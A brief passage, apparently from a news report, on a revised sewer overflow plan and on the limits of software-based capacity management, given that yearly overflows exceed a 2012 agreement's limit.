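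The revised plan still includes a larger treatment plant, three facilities to hold and treat excess water, and new or modified sewers. Even by Xylem's figures, about 250 million gallons a year were overflowing, more than five times the 46.9 million that the 2012 agreement allowed. Software can only make use of spare capacity, and a large enough storm fills every pipe and basin.
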